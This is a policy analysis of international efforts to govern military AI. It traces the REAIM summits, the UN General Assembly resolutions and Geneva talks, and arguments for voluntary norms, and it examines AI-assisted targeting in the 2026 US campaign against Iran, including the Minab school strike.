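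The text no longer includes the phrase "human control", and "control" appears only in "loss of control" and "chains of command and control". It also omits the Blueprint's passages on nuclear decisions and weapons of mass destruction. Some of those who endorsed the text still wanted more. Ghana, for example, endorsed it after telling the summit that the use of AI in defence must remain anchored in meaningful human control, according to iAfrica's *Ghana Backs Responsible AI Use in Military at Global REAIM Summit* (2026).

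In 2023, the drafters asked states to have a framework, and by 2026 they were suggesting what should be in it. But the 2026 text is weaker than the 2024 one on human control over AI.

### Who endorsed which text

| | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 |
| States attending | About 20 more than endorsed | 96 | 85 |
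| States endorsing at the close | More than 60 | 61 | 35 |
| Later official count | None | None | 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Hoekstra gave the 2023 total on the day the summit closed. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) puts it lower, at more than 50.

Sources also disagree about whether China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. A Romanian report based on Reuters, Mediafax's *SUA și China se abțin din declarația comună privind utilizarea IA*, gives the impression that China stayed out of both earlier texts. This is almost certainly a mistake. Courthouse News listed China among the countries that endorsed the Call to Action at the end of the Hague summit. Lee reported for Reuters in 2024, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, that China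 had endorsed the Hague text but refused to endorse the Seoul one. RSIS agrees. The Mediafax report covers both summits in one sentence and describes a single "plan of action", so it has probably applied China's refusal in Seoul to The Hague as well.

According to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), China sent a government delegation to Seoul that joined the ministerial dialogue but then declined to endorse the Blueprint. The same report names nine of the 61 endorsing states: South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine. All nine except the United States also endorsed the Pathways to Action.

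More states endorsed the A Coruña text after the summit ended. RSIS counted 40 endorsing states by 26 February, and the list that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *A Coruña Declaration* has 45. About two thirds of them are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia, Canada, Chile, Ecuador, Panama and four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal). The late endorsements narrowed but did not close the gap with the earlier summits. On the closing day in Seoul, almost two in three of the attending states endorsed the text, compared with about two in five in A Coruña.

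The Spanish list of states that endorsed the Pathways to Action includes Norway and Pakistan, which had both stayed outside the US Declaration when Depp reviewed it in 2024. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and argues that humanitarian law already requires human control, so it does not simply follow the US position. REAIM has therefore won support from at least a few governments that the US text had not. But the list includes only three of the nine nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan), and Russia, India and Israel are among those missing.

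### Why fifty delegations held back

According to Mediafax, several delegates and participants told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about what transatlantic relations would look like in a few months, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear in the preceding weeks that Washington might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. On this account, a government might have agreed with all of the Pathways to Action but chosen not to endorse it because the United States had declined to.

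The Spanish list gives this only weak support. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from it, although most other European Union members are there. All four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. But Finland, which has a much longer border with Russia, endorsed the text. The four may also have had military reasons for wanting fewer limits on how they use AI.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave a second explanation. He said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. They wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China advanced quickly. He thought the speed of those two countries made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

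The dilemma is an odd explanation for refusing this text, because a state that endorsed it would not have to give up any systems and could limit the information it shared to what its own security allowed. It makes more sense if governments expect the voluntary wording to become binding later, or expect their own parliaments and courts to cite it against them. Neither Brekelmans nor the unnamed delegates seem to have argued this in public.

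The third reason comes from Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process. She said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Of the three explanations, this one fits the texts best. The Call to Action asked for a national framework of any kind, while the Pathways to Action mentions audit trails, familiarisation periods and a named official, and an outsider can check whether a ministry has these. If she is right, the details that would make a text useful to officers also make states less willing to endorse it. Her explanation is only partial, since the American and Chinese absences would have made the text less attractive whatever its content.

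Some observers blamed the parallel talks on military AI that states had started at the United Nations. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement REAIM. But whatever the sponsors intended, a small foreign ministry could still have decided to save its effort for the UN, and RSIS offers no evidence that none did. The delay to Spain's summit, which was due in the second half of 2025, may also have mattered. RSIS thinks states lost some momentum while they waited.

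### The Global Commission's recommendations

At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry set up an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), to work out how states could govern military AI. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher. The commission met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe from July 2024 onwards and published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025.

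The commissioners took sole responsibility for their conclusions but let governments comment on drafts. Ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented, and all six countries later endorsed the Pathways to Action.

The title is also the central idea. Armed forces and companies should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development instead of adding it just before use. RSIS summarises the report's three guiding principles:

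- International law applies to military AI.
- States and developers need systematic, structured processes for designing, developing and testing systems throughout their life cycle.
- The people who develop and use these systems need support to exercise informed human agency.

"Informed human agency" is close to "human judgment", the term used in other texts on this subject. The emphasis on support is useful because it puts part of the responsibility on the institution that gives the officer her software, her training and ten seconds to decide.

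The five core recommendations are more specific, and the A Coruña text takes up two of them by RSIS's reading.

| GC REAIM's recommendation | In the Pathways to Action? |
|---|---|
| Anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes, paragraphs 8, 9 and 10 |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout the life cycle | Yes, paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21 |
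| Conclude a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use | No |
| Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue | No |
| Develop a central network of experts to share knowledge and build capacity | No |

Even two may be too many. The commission wanted policies that guarantee human responsibility, but two of the five paragraphs that RSIS cites for this recommendation begin with "encourage" and another with "emphasise". But RSIS is a little strict about the expert network. In paragraph 24, the endorsers support regional centres of excellence, hubs for sharing knowledge and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the same purposes without central management.

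The two accepted recommendations differ from the other three in who would have to act. A state can write a national policy or affirm existing law by itself, but a nuclear treaty would require agreement with other states. A permanent forum would need continuing money and staff, and RSIS expected states to be wary of new bodies for that reason.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), the commission's secretariat, was more positive. Its *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* presents the mention of the report in the Pathways to Action as evidence of a direct contribution to international policy. But in paragraph 4 of the Pathways, the endorsers only "take note" of the report and its recommendations, a phrase diplomats use when they do not want to say whether they agree.

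### Nairobi, April 2027

In February 2026, RSIS wrote that it was unclear whether anyone would host a fourth summit. On 19 June, at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva, Kenya announced a summit in Nairobi, which will be the first REAIM summit in Africa. It was first set for 7–8 April 2027 (Techarena, 2026). By October it had moved to 14–15 April, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), and that remains the latest date. Kenya's Ministry of Defence also reported in October that it was stepping up its preparations (*Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit*, 2026).

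Before the Seoul summit, Kenya's defence ministry joined the Netherlands and South Korea in hosting a regional workshop in Nairobi for officials and military personnel from 14 countries, according to defenceWeb's *Nairobi hosts workshop on AI in the military*. General Charles Kahariri, the head of Kenya's armed forces, told them that a comprehensive regulatory framework for military AI was essential. All four African states on the Spanish list took part in the workshop, but so did nine countries that are not on the list, including Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa and Rwanda. This suggests that regional consultations help to persuade governments to endorse but are rarely enough.

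Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, chaired the preparations and wants African perspectives to count for more in the discussion. The organisers plan to focus on putting existing commitments into practice, including by building national capabilities and preparing institutions. RSIS had recommended a similar focus and suggested that REAIM might stop producing outcome documents altogether. Capital FM's account of the plans does not mention a fourth outcome document.

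## The United Nations talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2024, within weeks of the Seoul summit. China had declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action there, and the organisers had left Russia out of REAIM because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security. All UN member states, including China and Russia, belong to the Assembly. The two governments have since steered three resolutions through its First Committee. The resolutions commit armed forces to very little, but they have provided first for a UN report, then for a three-day meeting, and most recently for a "structured dialogue".

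### A report, and a phrase in a preamble

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), the official text of resolution 79/239, mentions human judgment only in the preamble. This is the part of a resolution where states record what they have in mind, before the numbered paragraphs where they decide, request or encourage things. In the preamble, states call themselves "mindful" that they need to put safeguards in place, including "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force".

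The phrase closely follows the Blueprint but omits its wider call for human involvement in developing, deploying and using military AI. Because it concerns the use of force, it covers the officer who approves a strike on the house, but it may not cover an analyst who chose weeks earlier which phone numbers the software should watch, even though her choices helped decide which houses it would propose.

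The resolution also lacks the Call to Action's promise that humans will remain responsible for decisions. Its nearest equivalent defines responsible military AI as "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and used in compliance with international law. Here "accountable" describes the AI, whereas the Call to Action's promise was about the people held responsible for a strike.

In the first of nine numbered paragraphs, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which the preamble defines as running from "pre-design" through sale and procurement to decommissioning. In the next five, it mostly encouraged states to assess the implications, hold discussions and voluntarily help developing countries. Only the last three paragraphs set definite tasks, all for the UN itself. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on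 states' views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to invite views from companies, researchers and campaigners. It also put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It lists 22 sponsors of the draft, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United States.

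### What 31 governments told the Secretary-General

UNODA wrote to all governments in February 2025 and gave them until 11 April to reply. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), report A/80/78, summarises the replies and then prints them in full. Thirty-one states, about one in six UN members, met the deadline, as did the European Union. The states included China, Russia, Britain and France, but not the United States. Egypt was the only African state to meet the deadline, and Microsoft was the only company.

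The summary reports opinions without naming the governments that held them. It attributes them to "several States" or "some States", or uses the phrase "the view was expressed", which could mean a single government. The summary therefore shows the range of opinion well, but readers cannot reliably tell from it how many governments held each view.

The governments that replied broadly agreed that military AI brings both benefits and dangers, and they put speed first among both. They called it a chief advantage in analysing information and making decisions, but worried that it would leave people too little time to decide. Both points apply to the ten minutes the night-duty officer has for the proposed strike. If she spends the time checking, her side loses some of the speed it bought the software for.

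States also saw uses for AI in monitoring arms control agreements, clearing unexploded ordnance and investigating civilian casualties. They listed automation bias among the risks and attributed it to "insufficiently trained human operators". That explanation is too narrow, because even a well-trained officer can become careless after a run of sound proposals from an AI system.

States largely agreed that humans should remain accountable within a chain of command. They agreed less on what a person should be able to do before a strike. Many stressed human control at all times, and some used the phrases "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Others found these concepts insufficiently defined, and at least one government thought that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military uses of AI.

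The governments' views on legal form differed more widely:

- Some preferred a legally binding framework.
- Others saw no need for new legal measures at present.
- At least one thought that voluntary norms could form the basis of legal commitments later.
- Several opposed even the idea of norms for "responsible" development and use, because it did not enjoy consensus.

The last objection also applies to REAIM and the US Declaration, because "responsible" is the main word in both titles.

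Guterres said the Assembly's statement that international law applies to military AI was "an important baseline", but that important questions about how it applies were unresolved. He was concerned about human control in current conflicts and about the role of AI in fighting in densely populated areas. He also suggested that regional organisations develop their own confidence-building measures. His one formal recommendation was that states take "concrete steps" at the next Assembly session towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He did not specify whether the process should include negotiations or how decisions should be made.

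### Why the Assembly settled for "informal exchanges"

The Assembly responded in resolution 80/58 with a single three-day meeting. The paragraphs that UNODA quotes provide for "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. UNODA was to give the First Committee a written factual summary afterwards. In these paragraphs, the Assembly does not ask any government to adopt a rule on human judgment.

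In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, gives a personal account of the bargaining over the talks. Delegations complained that they could not tell what kind of meeting the sponsors were proposing. A suggestion of webinars got a lukewarm response, and the sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was broad enough for most delegations. Some delegations wanted confirmation that the talks would not prejudge their later positions, and one wanted the talks to have no official status. Shortly before the vote, several delegations were still trying to persuade the major powers that three days of talks was a modest request. Ong notes the irony that these "informal" exchanges became the most formal process the UN had yet held on governing military AI.

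Russia and the United States voted against them anyway. The committee's count was 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the committee. It records that the United States, which had voted yes in 2024, now voted no and warned against "a global governance regime". When the full Assembly voted on 1 December 2025, the count was 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The United Nations names the states that did not vote in favour:

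- Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.
- Abstaining: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia.

Only two states had opposed the 2024 resolution, so at least three of these five were new opponents. The United States went from sponsor to opponent within a year. Argentina's abstention is harder to interpret. In its reply to Guterres, it had asked states to guarantee "significant human control" and to avoid premature regulation of legitimate defensive technologies, but resolution 80/58 did not regulate anything.

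Votes in favour rose from 159 in 2024 to 167 in 2025, but 11 more states took part in the second vote, and the share in favour fell from about 96 per cent to 94 per cent. Support was still broad and included China, which voted for resolution 80/58 although it endorsed neither of the last two REAIM texts. Its vote committed it to much less than those texts would have, because the resolution only arranged a meeting.

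### Eighteen hours in Geneva

UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda for 15 to 17 June, divides 18 hours into 13 sessions. After three years of diplomacy, the second session began with the question "What is the 'military domain'?" States whose soldiers police borders need an answer before they can know what a rule would cover.

Three sessions, totalling four and a half hours, covered the AI life cycle from design to decommissioning. The session on deployment and use was the most relevant to the officer's problem. It included decision-support systems, and delegates were to discuss which kinds of supervision, override mechanism and "decision-validation processes" such systems need. Delegates had one hour before lunch on the last day for proposals for norms and two hours that afternoon for next steps.

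The agenda lists speakers from the Red Cross, Kenya's defence ministry, Microsoft, the Turkish defence company Havelsan and the Indian drone maker ideaForge, as well as Russian and Chinese researchers. The US government stayed away, although its forces had used the Maven Smart System in Iran a few months earlier and its officials could have explained how officers reviewed the targets. According to Just Security, the Chinese delegation used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia, which had also voted against the meeting, attended and submitted a working paper.

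Klare reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information. One intermediate option was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. The ban would prevent militaries from using AI to propose targets. The effect of the pledge is less clear, because a government could argue that the software only advised and that an officer made the decision.

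India's ambassador told the meeting that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must preserve human judgment throughout the life cycle, NDTV reports. Requiring judgment throughout the life cycle goes further than resolution 79/239, which ties judgment to the use of force, and would also cover the analyst with her list of phone numbers. But this was a statement of position and did not specify what any army should do.

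Campaigners and researchers raised two matters that tend to get little attention in the debate about targeting. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the charity Privacy International argued that human rights law already binds states throughout the life cycle of military AI, in peace as well as in war. That could matter for phone records used to propose a strike, since an army may collect them long before any fighting starts. Irma Arguello, who heads an Argentine foundation, spoke about buying AI. Her subsequent policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that states can import dependency along with the software and offers five governance questions to ask before signing a contract. The contract may be the only chance for a country that will never build its own targeting system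 to insist on an audit trail or a way to switch the system off.

Participants did not agree on any of the measures, and Klare describes Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed" to binding ones. But participants largely agreed that they should keep talking. According to Just Security, most states said they wanted a new UN process open to all, and many saw an open-ended working group, which every member state may join, as the obvious choice. Several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next.

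### The resolution of October 2026

The First Committee adopted the third resolution on 30 October 2026, under the same title as the first two, "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security". It received 171 votes in favour, eight more than in the committee's vote the year before. It adds a provision for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, which cites South Korea's foreign ministry. The sponsors kept the word "responsible" despite the objections in the replies to Guterres.

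An open-ended working group is a familiar UN body, usually with a chair, several sessions and a report that its members negotiate. A "structured dialogue" has no such standard form, so the name alone does not settle how long it will last, whether it may draft recommendations, or whether it would adopt them by vote or by consensus. The sponsors may have chosen the term for the same reason they chose "exchanges" in 2025, to avoid asking governments to agree to more than they were ready for, but this is a guess.

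The full Assembly is due to vote in December, and the dialogue has no mandate until the Assembly adopts the resolution. A reversal would be surprising, because the Assembly followed its committee in both earlier years and many of the 171 governments that voted for the resolution in committee would have to change their minds within weeks.

### Who can say no

Members of the General Assembly can create a forum by majority vote and then require it to work by consensus. The consensus requirement has more influence on what the forum produces than the decision to create it, because it gives each participating state a veto. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly for "important questions" and a simple majority for others, and the votes on military AI have easily met both thresholds.

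Suppose that delegates debated a rule that an officer must see the drone footage of a house before she sees how the software has classified it. By majority vote, 167 states could adopt the rule in a resolution despite objections from Russia and the United States. The resolution would be only a recommendation, and the two opponents could point out that they had never accepted it. Under consensus, Russia could insist that armies merely "consider" showing the footage first, or it could block the rule entirely. But Russia would have accepted any wording that survived, and other governments could remind it of that after a strike that went wrong.

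Consensus can let a few states block rules that many others support, as in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to continue talks, without committing to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Majority voting can produce a stronger treaty, but the states whose weapons it covers may not join. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, by vote in 2017. The treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

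At the June meeting, Russia said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make both Russia and the United States more willing to take part, since they could block any result that crossed their red lines. This is more convincing for Russia, which asked for the rule. Just Security considers it almost certain that the current US administration would not engage directly in any UN process on military AI. The sponsors could therefore give every participant a veto and still not bring in the United States. A later administration might join, and the veto would make that easier, but by then states that wanted majority voting would need everyone's agreement to restore it.

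A forum that only holds discussions can postpone choosing a voting rule. The June exchanges did not need one, because no delegation had to approve UNODA's factual summary. If the structured dialogue works the same way, the United States and Russia would risk little by attending, but the states that want rules on military AI would have nothing to adopt. The dispute over voting will become serious once someone asks the dialogue to approve a recommendation.

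### Five places to discuss one system

Some governments told Guterres that the group of experts on autonomous weapons was the best place to discuss all military AI. Others objected that its mandate was too specific and its membership too small. More than sixty UN members are not parties to the convention under which the group meets, so they can attend but cannot block or approve anything.

Russia prefers the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body that includes every member state and works by consensus. Russia argued that the commission could agree on practical guiding principles for military AI. The commission was an odd choice in 2026, because the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Just Security raises the possibility that the proposal was mischievous. Russia may also simply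 have preferred a universal forum in which it has a veto.

Ong proposes looking outside the UN to large defence conferences, where officials could begin with practical cooperation on testing and evaluation. She argues that disarmament diplomats have traditionally tried to restrict weapons, which puts off defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. Her model is the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting in Singapore where countries launched principles on protecting underwater infrastructure in 2026. The proposal makes some sense for testing, because the people who run the tests would attend. But Ong expects such talks to take place among like-minded defence establishments, so they would do less for a country that fears being the target of another army's software.

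UNIDIR has opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The institute's director said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to the Associated Press's *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). If the American contribution is recent, the United States may object only to UN bodies that could write rules, not to all UN work on military AI. The centre is preparing voluntary guidelines for defence companies, but it cannot negotiate on behalf of states.

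Supporters of a new UN process answer that each of these places leaves somebody or something out. The opposing argument is that states lack the time and staff for another process. The UN has recently had working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and Just Security warns that states of every size already struggle to participate properly in them. It also saw a timing problem, because the First Committee would vote in October 2026, before anyone knew whether the autonomous weapons talks would continue. The sponsors could either create an overlapping process or wait and lose momentum.

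They went ahead, and three weeks later the convention's parties extended their talks to 2028. In the same autumn, 163 states supported a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. If the Assembly confirms the structured dialogue, a small foreign ministry will have to follow it alongside the weapons talks, the Nairobi summit and UNIDIR's new forum. If an army linked the software that proposes the house to a drone that strikes without further approval, diplomats would discuss the software in one set of meetings and the drone in another, although the officer would see them as one system.

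## The case for voluntary norms first, and the record of endorsing states

The autonomous weapons talks had stalled, and a senior State Department official told Breaking Defense in March 2024 that the disagreements would continue but should not hold up work on other military uses of AI. The official denied that Washington was trying to bypass the UN. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who presented the draft Declaration in The Hague, spoke of "an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior" (Associated Press, 2023). She wanted these norms to allow for changes in how armed forces use AI.

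According to Teeratanabodee (2023), the Netherlands and South Korea convened the first REAIM summit because they were similarly concerned that military AI urgently needed norms. They had longer-term plans than the Americans did, since Hoekstra had promised to keep working towards international agreements.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, has made the argument most fully. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, and a later article that she wrote with Michael Horowitz, support a case that runs roughly as follows:

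1. Armed forces will adopt AI whatever diplomats decide.
2. Most of the harm will come from poorly tested systems and from users who do not understand them.
3. Governments can agree on good practice quickly, and it can cover decision-support systems, which a weapons treaty would miss.
4. Following shared practices gives governments a common understanding of the technology, which they will need before they can write stricter rules.

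### Adoption, and what goes wrong

Kahn compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine. It is useful for payroll and maintenance as well as targeting, and much of it comes from commercial companies. She expects it to spread to many states and armed groups, and events since 2024 have mostly proved her right. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes AI as integral to how the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are modernising targeting. Horowitz and Kahn warn that states are now fielding these systems under a "patchwork of haphazard policies", or possibly none at all.

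This shows that armies will use AI, but rules could still restrict some uses. Armies use chemistry to make fuel and explosives, yet most states have banned chemical weapons.

Kahn's main worry about harm is that AI systems are brittle. A program may work perfectly in tests and then fail in the field because its training data were too limited or an enemy tampered with them. If it fails near a border, the other side may mistake the malfunction for an attack. Users who trust the program too much are less likely to catch the failure. This part of the argument appeals to armies because they also want their equipment to work. A defence ministry that rejects every treaty on AI may still want better test methods.

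The word "most" is harder to defend, because nobody has published a count of military AI accidents by cause. The argument also leaves out harm from systems that work as intended. If an army's orders allow heavy civilian casualties, accurate software and well-trained officers will help it carry out those orders faster.

### Speed and coverage

The United States went from a draft to an endorsed text in nine months, and a year later 57 other governments had endorsed it. In an article that CNAS republished, Kahn called the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and said they could be a practical path towards a binding agreement. She thought the autonomous weapons talks had become bogged down over "a type of system that doesn't exist yet". She overstated this, because according to the same article, warships already carry defences that can shoot down missiles automatically.

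Her point about coverage is stronger. Breaking Defense gives the American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel as examples of systems the Declaration addresses, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could miss both. The State Department official also wanted legal reviews, training and auditable methods for "back office" software, which a ban on weapons would not cover.

Governments agreed quickly partly because the texts committed them to little, and fewer endorsed the more specific text from A Coruña. States seem less prepared to discuss military AI in general than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 states sent the UN their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, compared with 31 on other military AI a year later. They infer that states have more capacity to discuss autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. If so, a wider agenda may make it easier to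 agree on a text but slow progress on substance.

### From shared practice to later rules

Kahn treats the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, a step states take to show one another what they are doing and so reduce the risk of war by mistake. Her Cold War models are the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the advance notice of large troop movements that states promised at Helsinki in 1975. Each dealt with a narrow problem, and together they made surprises less likely. She therefore insists that the Declaration "cannot be the only step". She also asks for a separate commitment on nuclear weapons, expert dialogues on how to evaluate machine learning, and a way to measure progress.

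The comparison is useful, but it also shows what the Declaration lacks. The Cold War measures linked adversaries, whereas the Declaration mostly linked the United States to its allies and partners. The Cold War measures also covered activities the other side could observe, such as military exercises, so a government could detect an exercise it had not been told about by seeing the tanks. Governments have no such way to check whether foreign officers have learned to resist automation bias.

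CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a study by two analysts at the institute that runs the GC REAIM secretariat, describes how a norm usually spreads. A few governments propose it, a critical number of important states accept it, and it eventually becomes part of how officials think and behave. The vocabulary of military AI has made some progress of this kind, as UN resolution 79/239 took its phrase about human judgment from the REAIM Blueprint. There is less evidence of shared practice. The Declaration's working groups had about ten months between the first plenary and the change of American administration, which is too short to disprove Kahn's theory but does show how much the plan depended on one government's staff and money.

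### What endorsing states have done since

Evidence that the Declaration changed a state's conduct would be a policy that the state published after endorsing it, that contained something new, and that the state would probably not have adopted anyway. US policies don't meet this standard because they predate the Declaration. Kahn acknowledges this and considers it a missed opportunity that Washington led by example for years without urging other countries to adopt similar rules. The main US forum for sharing practice, the AI Partnership for Defense, had only 16 participating countries.

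Many European endorsers had also made similar commitments through NATO, which adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in October 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. NATO members had therefore accepted much of the Declaration's content two years before the endorsed text appeared.

In November 2024, a year after Britain endorsed the Declaration, its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a department-wide directive on dependable AI. The directive puts into practice principles that the ministry had published in June 2022. The 2022 policy had also called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which people could provide by setting a weapon's limits in advance, without watching each strike. This sequence suggests that Britain was following its own earlier plan, though it may have written the directive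 with the Declaration in mind.

South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described their practice at the 2024 plenary, but in closed session. The State Department official hoped that poorer countries would "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in military AI. A voluntary text could matter most for these countries, since a ministry with no policy has more to learn from ten measures than the Pentagon does, but so far this is mainly a hope.

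The CIGI study, the closest thing to a systematic assessment, maps 13 international initiatives, at least seven of which deal specifically with military AI. It sorts their content into seven focus areas and looks for strengths, overlaps and gaps. The study finds that the initiatives often agree that existing law applies, but it finds little further agreement that could meaningfully guide states. However, it compares texts and does not count how many armies have changed their testing or training.

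Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar judgment about implementation. They credit the Declaration with serious attention to the technical side of AI through its measures on documentation, testing and safeguards. But they find that across the field, details of how governments will carry out their principles are "consistently missing". Their finding carries some weight because Afina also advised the REAIM process and is not hostile to voluntary norms.

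The measure of progress that Kahn wanted would be hard to produce, because researchers would have to rely on whatever each ministry chose to publish. From what is public, the Declaration seems mostly to have collected practices that its better-equipped endorsers already had.

### Maven in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a hard test for the Declaration. The United States wrote the text and had never formally withdrawn from it, and its forces relied on the kind of decision-support system the text was meant to cover.

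Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it at a Palantir conference on 12 March. The software helps identify a target, finds the friendly unit best placed to hit it, and suggests an angle of attack and munitions. A commander can then choose a strike by clicking on the screen. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the system has included Anthropic's Claude language model since late 2024. Officers can ask for a list of radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance, and after a strike the system can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system also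 drafts a legal justification for each strike.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. RUSI suggests that this scale and pace were new, but the use of AI in targeting was not. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

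An outsider cannot judge from the number of strikes how carefully anyone reviewed them. Fifty officers on duty around the clock on the first day would have had more than an hour for each of the 1,000 targets, while five would have had about seven minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets months earlier. An outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent and what share of proposals they rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

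### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 175, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

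President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

The American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

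Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that the causes included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times).

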